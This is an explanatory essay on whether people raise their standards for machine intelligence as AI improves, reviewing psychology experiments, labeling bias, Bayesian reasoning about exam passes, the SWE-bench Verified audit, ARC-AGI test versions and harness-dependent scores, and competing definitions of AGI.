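In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020), Cha, Baek and colleagues applied the theory to machines. In a preliminary study, they found that AI's defeat of a human Go champion threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines tended to value other human attributes, such as emotional responsiveness, more than a control group did.

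The pattern fits the psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between traits that set people apart from animals, such as rationality and refinement, and traits that set them apart from machines, such as warmth and emotional responsiveness. Someone who feels that a Go program has matched human reason can still see warmth as distinctively human. But Cha and colleagues measured which attributes people prize. Their participants had never proposed Go as a test, so the study doesn't show people revising a standard they had set.

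Santoro and Monin, both then at Stanford University, reported a larger set of experiments in *The AI Effect* (2023), with 5,111 participants across five studies. They began with 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI seems to share, such as using logic, language and memory. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. These raters scored humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

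In the main experiment, described in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article on the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

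Santoro and Monin had also expected the AI readers to rate the shared attributes lower, but these readers considered logic and language as essential as the tree readers did. Someone who moves the goalposts withdraws a criterion, whereas the AI readers only gave more weight to love and morality. Santoro and Monin call their result the "AI effect", but it differs from the older complaint that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. A person can consider love essential to being human without thinking it has anything to do with intelligence.

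Later studies in the series tested two other explanations. Readers might have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, or they might react this way to any non-human thing that seems humanlike. The effect persisted in both tests, and in another study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it. The effect could also arise without any sense of threat, because someone who has just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "what separates people from AI". Similarly, a Parisian might describe Paris differently after a conversation about London than after one about a village.

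These participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use such tools every day still react this way. In a later experiment, however, reported in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated human capacities before and after they saw ChatGPT's answers. Afterwards they were less inclined to regard either acting or feeling as uniquely human. The two results are compatible, since an attribute can be essential to people without being unique to them. But people who think machines may have feelings too will find it harder to define humanity by them.

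People don't always emphasise what machines lack, either. *AI assessment changes human behavior* reports a study in which 2,370 people ranked attributes as part of an assessment. Those who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human one, but the difference was tiny (a correlation of 0.06). It reversed when the researchers first asked participants to think of reasons why an algorithm might pay attention to emotions. Unlike readers of a magazine article, job applicants who want to please a machine have a motive to stress the attributes they share with it.

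### When someone explains the program

Another proposed cause is that a program stops seeming intelligent once people learn how it works. Weizenbaum made this argument in 1966, in the paper that introduced ELIZA. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and put the user's words into a template. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it could ask how long they had been unhappy, without any information about what unhappiness is. Weizenbaum wrote that when someone explains such a program in plain language, its "magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". He hoped his paper would have this effect on readers.

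But explaining a program didn't always end its effect on people. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few messages with ELIZA, even though she had watched him work on it for months and must have known it was only a program.

Few experiments test the effect of explanation directly. In a 2020 study, Caroline van Straten and colleagues had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with a small humanoid robot. They told some of the children that the robot had no intelligence, feelings or self-awareness. These children saw the robot as less humanlike and trusted it less than the other children did, but felt just as close to it. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers told the children the conclusion along with the facts. A fairer test would be to describe how the robot chooses its words and let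 the children decide whether it is intelligent.

Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* describes a similar drop in approval among adults who understand how image generators work, though their objection is moral and has little to do with how intelligent the generator is. In surveys of chatbot users, by contrast, people who use ChatGPT more attribute more consciousness to it. But frequent use doesn't teach people what happens inside the model. No explanation of a large language model is as short as the one for ELIZA, because "it predicts the next word" describes the task and not how the model does it. If explaining machines makes them seem unintelligent, large language models should seem intelligent for longer than ELIZA did.

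### Comparing machines with an idealised person

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* in a 2013 article on animal minds. It combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which is making up an explanation without realising it. According to Buckner, researchers commit this error when they define a mental ability by human performance and exaggerate how well humans perform. For example, a sceptic may say that a chimpanzee doesn't understand what others see because it only follows cues such as eye direction. The sceptic assumes that people manage without such cues.

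Buckner later made the same criticism of how people judge neural networks. In Simmons's article, for example, Monin recalls hearing people dismiss each advance in AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching". He points out that people also learn by imitation and that human reasoning is full of shortcuts and biases.

There is good evidence that people exaggerate how well they reason. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. A critic who requires a machine to choose for the reasons it gives may be setting a standard that people only believe they meet.

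The evidence that this exaggeration makes people harsher on machines is indirect. In Jones and Bergen's first two Turing tests, interrogators judged about a third of the real people to be machines. Many of those people evidently fell short of the interrogators' idea of a person, but anyone who has been warned to expect a machine will be suspicious. A better experiment would show everyone the same machine's test results and show only half of them how ordinary people had done. If Buckner is right, those who saw the human scores should judge the machine less harshly.

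### The same work under two labels

Labeling experiments keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its maker. In the first experiment of *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, 249 participants experienced the same AI-generated piece, but the researchers told about half that the artist was human.

| Rating | Believed the artist was human | Believed the artist was AI | Difference in standard deviations |
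|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion the work evoked | 4.09 | 3.17 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity of the artist | 5.84 | 4.03 | 0.68 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations means that a random person from the "human" group would report more emotion than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference. For ratings of the artist's sensitivity, the figure is about 68 per cent. The difference in emotion, though smaller, is stronger evidence of bias because everyone had experienced the same work. People who rate an AI artist as less sensitive may just be stating what they believe about AI.

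Four experiments in *Defending humankind* (2023) link such results to the belief that humans are distinctive. Participants found the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, which would fit with their defending that belief. But people who think machines can't be creative have reason to rate a machine's work as less creative whether or not they feel threatened. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* adds that people marked down work labeled as AI-made even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work.

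The size of the penalty may depend on the setting. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* reports that de Rooij's meta-analysis of visual art studies found an especially strong bias in online experiments. He plans to repeat the work in galleries and museums, where visitors have more to judge by than an image and a caption.

The label also affects how people see the task and their own creativity. Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed identical public health slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, attributing them either to an AI system or to a human professional. People found the task less meaningful when they thought AI had written the slogans. But Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that people became more confident in their own creativity after seeing work they attributed to AI than to a peer.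 If creative AI mainly threatened people, we might expect their confidence to fall.

For other kinds of work, an AI label raises people's opinion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) gave people numerical advice on questions such as a stranger's weight or the future popularity of a song. People relied on the same advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The penalty appears for art, where people think feelings matter, but can reverse for calculation, so a general dislike of machines doesn't explain it.

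### Crediting machines with too much

The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to attribute understanding or feelings to a program because its output resembles a person's. Weizenbaum wrote that even brief contact with his program, ELIZA, could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to the "computers as social actors" theory, which *Beyond the Machine* summarises, people automatically treat technology as they would treat another person. In a 1999 experiment, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Peter Carney had people work with a computer and then rate it. People gave higher ratings when the same computer asked the questions than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings, though they denied doing this.

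People can know that a machine has no mind and still treat it as though it had one. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly attribute beliefs and goals to systems they admit have neither. They do so most consistently when the system uses language and responds to what they say.

Surveys of chatbot users may overstate how common the ELIZA effect is. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans a similar question, to be answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not conscious) to 100 (definitely conscious). The median answer was 6, so most of the 57 per cent who chose a number above 1 may just have been unwilling to rule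 consciousness out.

A chatbot's style affects such judgements more than its knowledge does. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes experiments in which chatbots seemed more conscious when they used an emotional tone, referred to their own past or admitted that they might be wrong. However, *AI models as consciousness attributors* notes that the same cue can make a chatbot seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another. What people are told beforehand also matters. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, researchers gave participants different descriptions of the same chatbot's motives. Those who believed that it cared about them rated it as more empathetic and better at its job.

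People may overestimate and underestimate machines for the same reason. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, discusses several biases that lead people to overestimate the chance that AI is conscious. One is treating humans as the model for all other cases. Because intelligence, language and consciousness occur together in people, someone who meets a machine that talks may assume it is also intelligent and conscious. Someone who is certain that the machine isn't conscious may conclude from the same association that it can't be intelligent.

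### When each bias dominates

The answer depends first on which ability people are judging. Colombatto and colleagues also asked their participants to rate, again from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for those related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Most people in that sample therefore accepted that ChatGPT was somewhat intelligent but thought it had little capacity for feelings. Santoro and Monin's readers put extra weight on much the same attributes.

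Participants also answered questions about the populations of countries, then could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time. Switching didn't make them noticeably more accurate, because the advice was really earlier participants' answers and was no more accurate than their own.

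How capable the machine seems also matters. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people saw a robot that danced and seemed to show emotion. When the researchers described its abilities as moderate, people came to see humans as more mechanical or animal-like. When they gave it superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, the effect reversed. One explanation is that people put a robot with familiar abilities in the same category as humans, which lowers their view of humans, but contrast an extraordinary robot with humans. If so, people should confuse machines with people more often while machines are within the human range, and defend human distinctiveness more often as machines move beyond the best human level. This is a conjecture about AI, because the experiments used one kind of robot and measured people's views of humans.

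How people encounter the machine probably matters too. ELIZA's users had a private conversation with a program that responded to them, while people in the label experiments looked at a finished work labeled as machine-made. The same person could easily confide in a chatbot and still dismiss its poetry.

### Changes over time

Most of these experiments take one measurement from each participant, so they can't show standards rising over the years. A few recent studies repeat the same question with new groups of people. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...", and collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. They scored how humanlike each metaphor was by using a language model to compare the likelihood of human and non-human pronouns. Calling AI a teacher counts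 as humanlike, for example, because "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the metaphors became 34 per cent more humanlike and 41 per cent warmer.

These metaphors suggest that people have become more willing to attribute warmth to AI, whereas we would expect them to become less willing if they were defending it as a human speciality. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) also found that Americans attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021. According to OwnYourAI, a consultancy that summarised the survey, average ratings rose from 62.7 to 67.1 for thinking analytically and from 33.7 to 36.5 for having feelings.

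Consciousness may be an exception. In Colombatto and colleagues' sample from the summer of 2024, 43 per cent said ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experience, compared with 33 per cent in a survey 13 months earlier. The later participants also did the advice task, but those who did it before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher consciousness ratings, so the task probably didn't cause the extra denials. People may have raised their standards a little as AI improved, or they may have corrected an early mistake as they became more familiar with it.

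Both this comparison and the metaphor study used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, even though the two groups were similar in age and sex.

The best evidence of critics changing their criteria comes from art. *Moving the Goal Posts* examined discussions in art forums on Reddit and reviews on the art website Artnet. After ChatGPT's release, the writers gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI than to criteria that do. In a follow-up experiment, people who evaluated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI when judging the human-made sculpture than people who had seen only human work. This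 suggests that exposure to AI can cause the change. The online writing is closer to expert judgement, but the change there could have other causes, since different people may have been writing before and after the release, and artists were also arguing about copyright at the time.

Experts may not react as volunteers do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found similar forecasts among 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, who on average put the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2050 at about 50 and 53 per cent respectively. But these forecasts are little evidence of whether either group would keep to a criterion once a machine met it. Unlike laboratory volunteers, a critic who has published a criterion has a reputation to protect, which could make them slower to change it or quicker to explain it away.

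Several of these theories require people to feel threatened by AI, and many do. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey that asked Americans to choose between two statements. Sixty-four per cent chose the one saying that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 per cent chose the one saying that it will free people to find greater purpose. But someone can fear losing their job to a machine and still be willing to call it intelligent.

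To test whether people raise their standard for intelligence after a machine meets it, an experimenter would have to ask them what would be sufficient for intelligence, show half of them a machine that meets their criterion, and then ask everyone again. A research plan in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers part of this. It proposes to follow people through repeated encounters with AI and describes this as the first test of how such encounters change their beliefs about its mind over time. It would measure how much of a mind people attribute to AI, so the researchers could miss a participant raising the standard for intelligence.

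## When raising the standard is justified

Someone who asks for a harder test after a machine passes may be defending the idea that humans are special, or may have learned that the old test was weaker evidence of ability than it seemed. A test that is good evidence of general ability in a person can be weak evidence of it in a machine. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so an examiner can test a few of a person's abilities and infer many of the rest. Law examiners don't check whether a candidate can follow a conversation or notice that a client has left something out, because nearly everyone who passes the written paper can do those things.

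A machine may pass without having any of these other abilities. For this reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, don't accept language models' above-average IQ scores as proof of human-level general intelligence.

### One exam, two candidates

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change an observer's mind:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result with general ability ÷ chance of the result without it)

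Suppose a person and a machine sit the same professional exam, and "general ability" means being able to do most of the profession's ordinary work. An observer who knows nothing else about them gives each a 50 per cent chance of having this ability, or odds of 1 to 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with general ability | 90% | 95% |
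| Chance of passing without it | 10% | 80% |
| Observer's confidence after a pass | 90% | 54% |
| Observer's confidence after a fail | 10% | 20% |

The person is nine times as likely to pass with general ability as without it, so a pass raises the observer's estimate that the person has it from 50 per cent to 90. The machine may have trained on thousands of old exam papers and would probably pass with or without general ability. Its pass multiplies the odds by only 1.19, which raises the observer's estimate from 50 per cent to 54.

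The machine's failure would be more informative than its success, because failing would lower the observer's confidence from 50 per cent to 20. An exam like this is a useful requirement for machines, although passing it proves almost nothing.

Suppose the observer had at first assumed that a machine without general ability would pass only 10 per cent of the time, as a person without it would. The pass would have raised the observer's confidence to about 90 per cent. On learning about the old exam papers, the observer lowers it to 54 per cent. This corrects a mistaken estimate, although it looks like moving the goalposts because the machine has done what was asked.

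Anyone who dislikes a result can raise the standard by deciding afterwards that the exam must have been easy for a machine. That judgment therefore needs evidence other than the pass itself, such as finding the exam questions in the training data or seeing the machine fail at closely related tasks.

More evidence can also restore confidence. Suppose the machine takes a second exam, written after its training ended, which it would have a 90 per cent chance of passing with general ability and a 30 per cent chance without it. A pass triples the odds that the machine has general ability and raises the observer's confidence from 54 per cent to 78 per cent. Passing ten exams like the first would instead raise it to about 85 per cent if the results were independent. If the machine passed all ten by recalling old exam papers, the last nine would add almost nothing.

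### Leaked answers and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had both leaked answers and faulty grading. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a description of a real software bug and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. The model writes a fix, and automated tests that it can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version. AI developers came to report scores on it routinely.

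In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit, published that February, to find out whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required some detail that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

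The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. A faultless programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score only about 84 per cent, so a model at 80.9 per cent had little room to improve without having seen them.

But the models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the test. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI compares this to showing students the questions and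 answers before an exam.

Faulty grading lowers scores and leaked answers raise them, so nobody can tell from the score alone how well a model programs. OpenAI sells coding models and had an interest in how people measured them, but the independent institute Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then later audited it and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI had good reason to drop the old test, but the replacement needed checking too.

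### Why the ARC puzzles changed twice

Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles so that memorised answers wouldn't help. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* why they replaced those puzzles. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries combined solved 49 per cent, mostly by brute force, trying enormous numbers of candidate programs until one fitted the examples. A computer can solve a puzzle this way without having the ability the puzzles were supposed to measure, which is working out a new rule efficiently.

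The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and released about 10,000 scores, each of which could leak a little information about the puzzles. Only two people had tried the hidden puzzles in the original checks, too few for a human baseline, and their scores of 97 and 98 per cent left little room to measure anyone more able. Chollet and colleagues say they began work on the second version in late 2021, three years before o3 did well on the first.

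*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two main reasons for a third version of the test. Its designers wanted to test abilities that still puzzles can't, and they suspected that companies' models had trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning correctly matched numbers to colours using the puzzles' code, which their instructions hadn't mentioned. Such practice makes the puzzles a poor test of how a model copes with something new, even though it isn't the same as copying answers.

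ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The scoring formula divides a human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among people who finished the level, by the number of moves the player makes, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that needs 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent.

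The designers also argue that the test has to change as AI improves, because the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence is "definitionally a moving target". This reason is weaker because they look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so machines will do badly on each new version at first, however able they are at other things. Someone could just as easily collect tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people. A low score on a new ARC test shows that a gap remains, but not how large it is compared with everything machines already do as well as people.

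### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It lets the model carry notes from one move to the next, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it kept the private reasoning between moves and condensed the earlier parts of a long game.

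| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons, but that hardly matters because Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

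OpenAI had complained about the Standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the two memory features. Without these features, the model had to work out the game again at every move. The official harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

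Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the official test. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that these scores came from different harnesses and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human players could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. Its memory features are also general ones that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, so they give the model no hints about the games.

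Some harnesses do include such hints. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. Much of the credit for the higher score belongs to the people who wrote the harness.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this was wrong. It said Astra had passed human parity on this measure but did not claim that Astra was generally intelligent.

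### When the test hides the ability

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to decide whether a failure is due to a missing ability or only to an obstacle in the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same care to machines. He uses "competence" for an underlying capacity and "performance" for the behaviour that a test records.

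A baby may drop a favourite toy because it has poor control of its hands, not because it doesn't know that things fall. When researchers instead show babies an object that floats without support, the babies stare at it for longer, as if surprised. Removing a physical obstacle from a test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

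Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or choosing a different task for each so that both can show the same ability. For example, tiny changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program mistake a cat for a dog, though people see nothing unusual. Elsayed and colleagues added a simulated human retina to the programs. The changes needed to fool the programs then became visible, and people who were shown the pictures for a moment made the same mistake.

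Firestone and a colleague, Zhou, tried the reverse with meaningless patterns that a program, forced to choose from a fixed list of labels, had identified as familiar objects such as a crossword puzzle. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the program more often than they would have by chance.

Other differences remained after these allowances. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. Firestone found no limit on either the people or the networks that would explain the gap. The result applies only to networks of that type from before 2020.

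Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, identify two ways people underrate language models. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is overlooking the possibility that something other than a lack of the ability in question caused a failure. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

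Their other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is refusing to credit a machine with an ability because it doesn't work the way a person does. A machine that looks up sums in a memorised table can't really add, because it will fail on any sum that isn't there, but one with a general method can, however strange the method is. In the exam example, too, a pass is weak evidence if the machine's method works only on that exam, but a method unlike a human's may still work elsewhere.

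In an earlier version of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) consider the objection that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so it must be the standard. They agree that researchers have to start with human thought, but think human abilities should guide the search without becoming requirements.

An enthusiast could use such allowances to blame the test for every failure. Something should count as an obstacle only if it is separate from the ability being tested and performance improves without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when it could keep its reasoning, but it was still below the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored. Lack of memory therefore explained only part of the gap.

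Critics sometimes hold AI to standards that people don't meet either, a habit Buckner named anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how linguists could do this with grammar. They excuse a person's slips as lapses of memory or attention, yet may expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with knowing the rules. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar comparison with optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without casting doubt on human intelligence. Yet critics have treated the odd mistakes of image programs as proof that the programs understand nothing. A strange mistake can be a good reason to keep a program out of a car, but that is a question of safety, which needs a separate standard.

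### Checks for a fair revision

Four questions help to separate learning from evasion when someone replaces a standard:

- Did they offer the old standard as sufficient, or only as necessary?
- Did they state the new one before they saw the result?
- Do they hold people to it too?
- Does it predict performance outside the test?

A critic moves the goalposts only by abandoning a standard that was sufficient. Stating the new standard in advance keeps the critic from choosing whatever the machine happens to fail, and applying it to people shows whether it would disqualify humans too. The new standard's predictive power matters most, because prediction is the reason for having a test. A revision can still improve the measurement even if the critic makes it late and grudgingly.

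In chess, the case for raising the standard is mixed. Hofstadter had treated unbeatable chess as a sign of general intelligence, so he withdrew a standard he had considered sufficient, while Searle had never accepted any standard as sufficient. Some critics chose their replacements only once chess computers were winning, though Saffo suggested Go twenty years before AlphaGo. The replacements also differ in whether people could meet them and whether anyone could check. Nearly anyone can go out for a hot fudge sundae, but few people could compose music to Hofstadter's standard, and nobody can check whether a composer has a soul.

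Chess skill predicts little about what else a machine can do. Deep Blue could beat the world champion and do almost nothing else, so critics were right to stop treating chess as evidence of general ability in machines, even if they had been wrong to rely on it. Most of the standards they replaced it with, such as wanting a sundae or having a soul, were no better, because they don't predict which tasks a machine can do.

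ARC-AGI-3 does better on the first two questions. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a full score wouldn't prove general intelligence, so it isn't moving the goalposts by declining to call Astra generally intelligent. But the designers also presented the official scores as a guide to how close models are to human-level general intelligence, so a near-perfect score should count as some evidence that a model is close.

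ARC Prize had announced the new kind of test well in advance. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates the preview to July 2025, two months after the best models scored only about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Before the full release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the test would require. ARC Prize says it is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Those could be fair standards for later models, but they came after Astra's result, so they can't be a reason to discount it.

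Whether people meet the ARC-AGI-3 standard depends on the score required. The claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent. If that is right, Astra probably beat the average tester even with the Standard harness, because the estimate comes from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Few people could pass a test of improving AI systems, so failing one would not show that a machine was below the average human level.

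It is still unclear how well ARC scores predict performance elsewhere. The designers credit the first version with detecting the arrival, in late 2024, of models that reason before answering. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI says it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. A better check would compare many models' ARC-AGI-3 scores with how well they learn to use unfamiliar software. If the scores predicted nothing that older tests had missed, ARC-AGI-3 would be harder than the earlier versions but no better as a measure of general ability.

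## Which human sets the standard, and whether parity can be recognised when it arrives

Even a test that predicts performance well can't show that a machine has reached the human level until someone chooses which humans to compare it with. Most definitions of human-level AI are definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), and they differ widely in which people they use as the standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort to allow.

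### The people in the definitions

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, ranks machines by their percentile among skilled adults. A "Competent" machine reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and Deep Blue is classed as a narrow Virtuoso. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the main bands.

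The word "skilled" makes these bands more demanding than they look. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose one adult in ten can write computer programs. A machine at the 50th percentile of those programmers outperforms half of them and everyone who can't program, which puts it at the 95th percentile of all adults. The general version requires this across a wide range of skills, and a person who is average among programmers is rarely also average among translators and accountants.

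*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids combining many people's skills in this way. It defines AGI as matching "a well-educated adult", and explicitly not the combined knowledge of all such adults. It divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, and requires a score of 100 per cent for AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

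It is hard to say where a well-educated adult ranks among other people. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) quotes census figures showing that 37 per cent of Americans aged 25 and over have at least a bachelor's degree. If education tracked ability perfectly, the middle graduate would be at about the 82nd percentile of all adults. Education tracks ability only loosely, so the real figure is lower. Most graduates may also be unable to get a full score. Two of the sample questions are about the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few people know both.

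The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher standard. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes the level as "the top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.

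Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions about AGI, each requiring one system to pass several tests. For "weakly general" AI, the system must do well in a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach about the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The stricter question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores on MMLU and on programming problems, and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. Neither question uses a single human standard. The weaker one uses a good student for mathematics and an ordinary person for conversation, and it sets no particular human standard for the game.

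Forecasters have used many other levels. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, chose a Turing test against a person in the top 5 per cent who can consult experts. The AI Futures Project requires a system as good as the top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and one reader objected that the forecast can't be checked until someone defines "virtually".

### How much of the gap between forecasts comes from definitions

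| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
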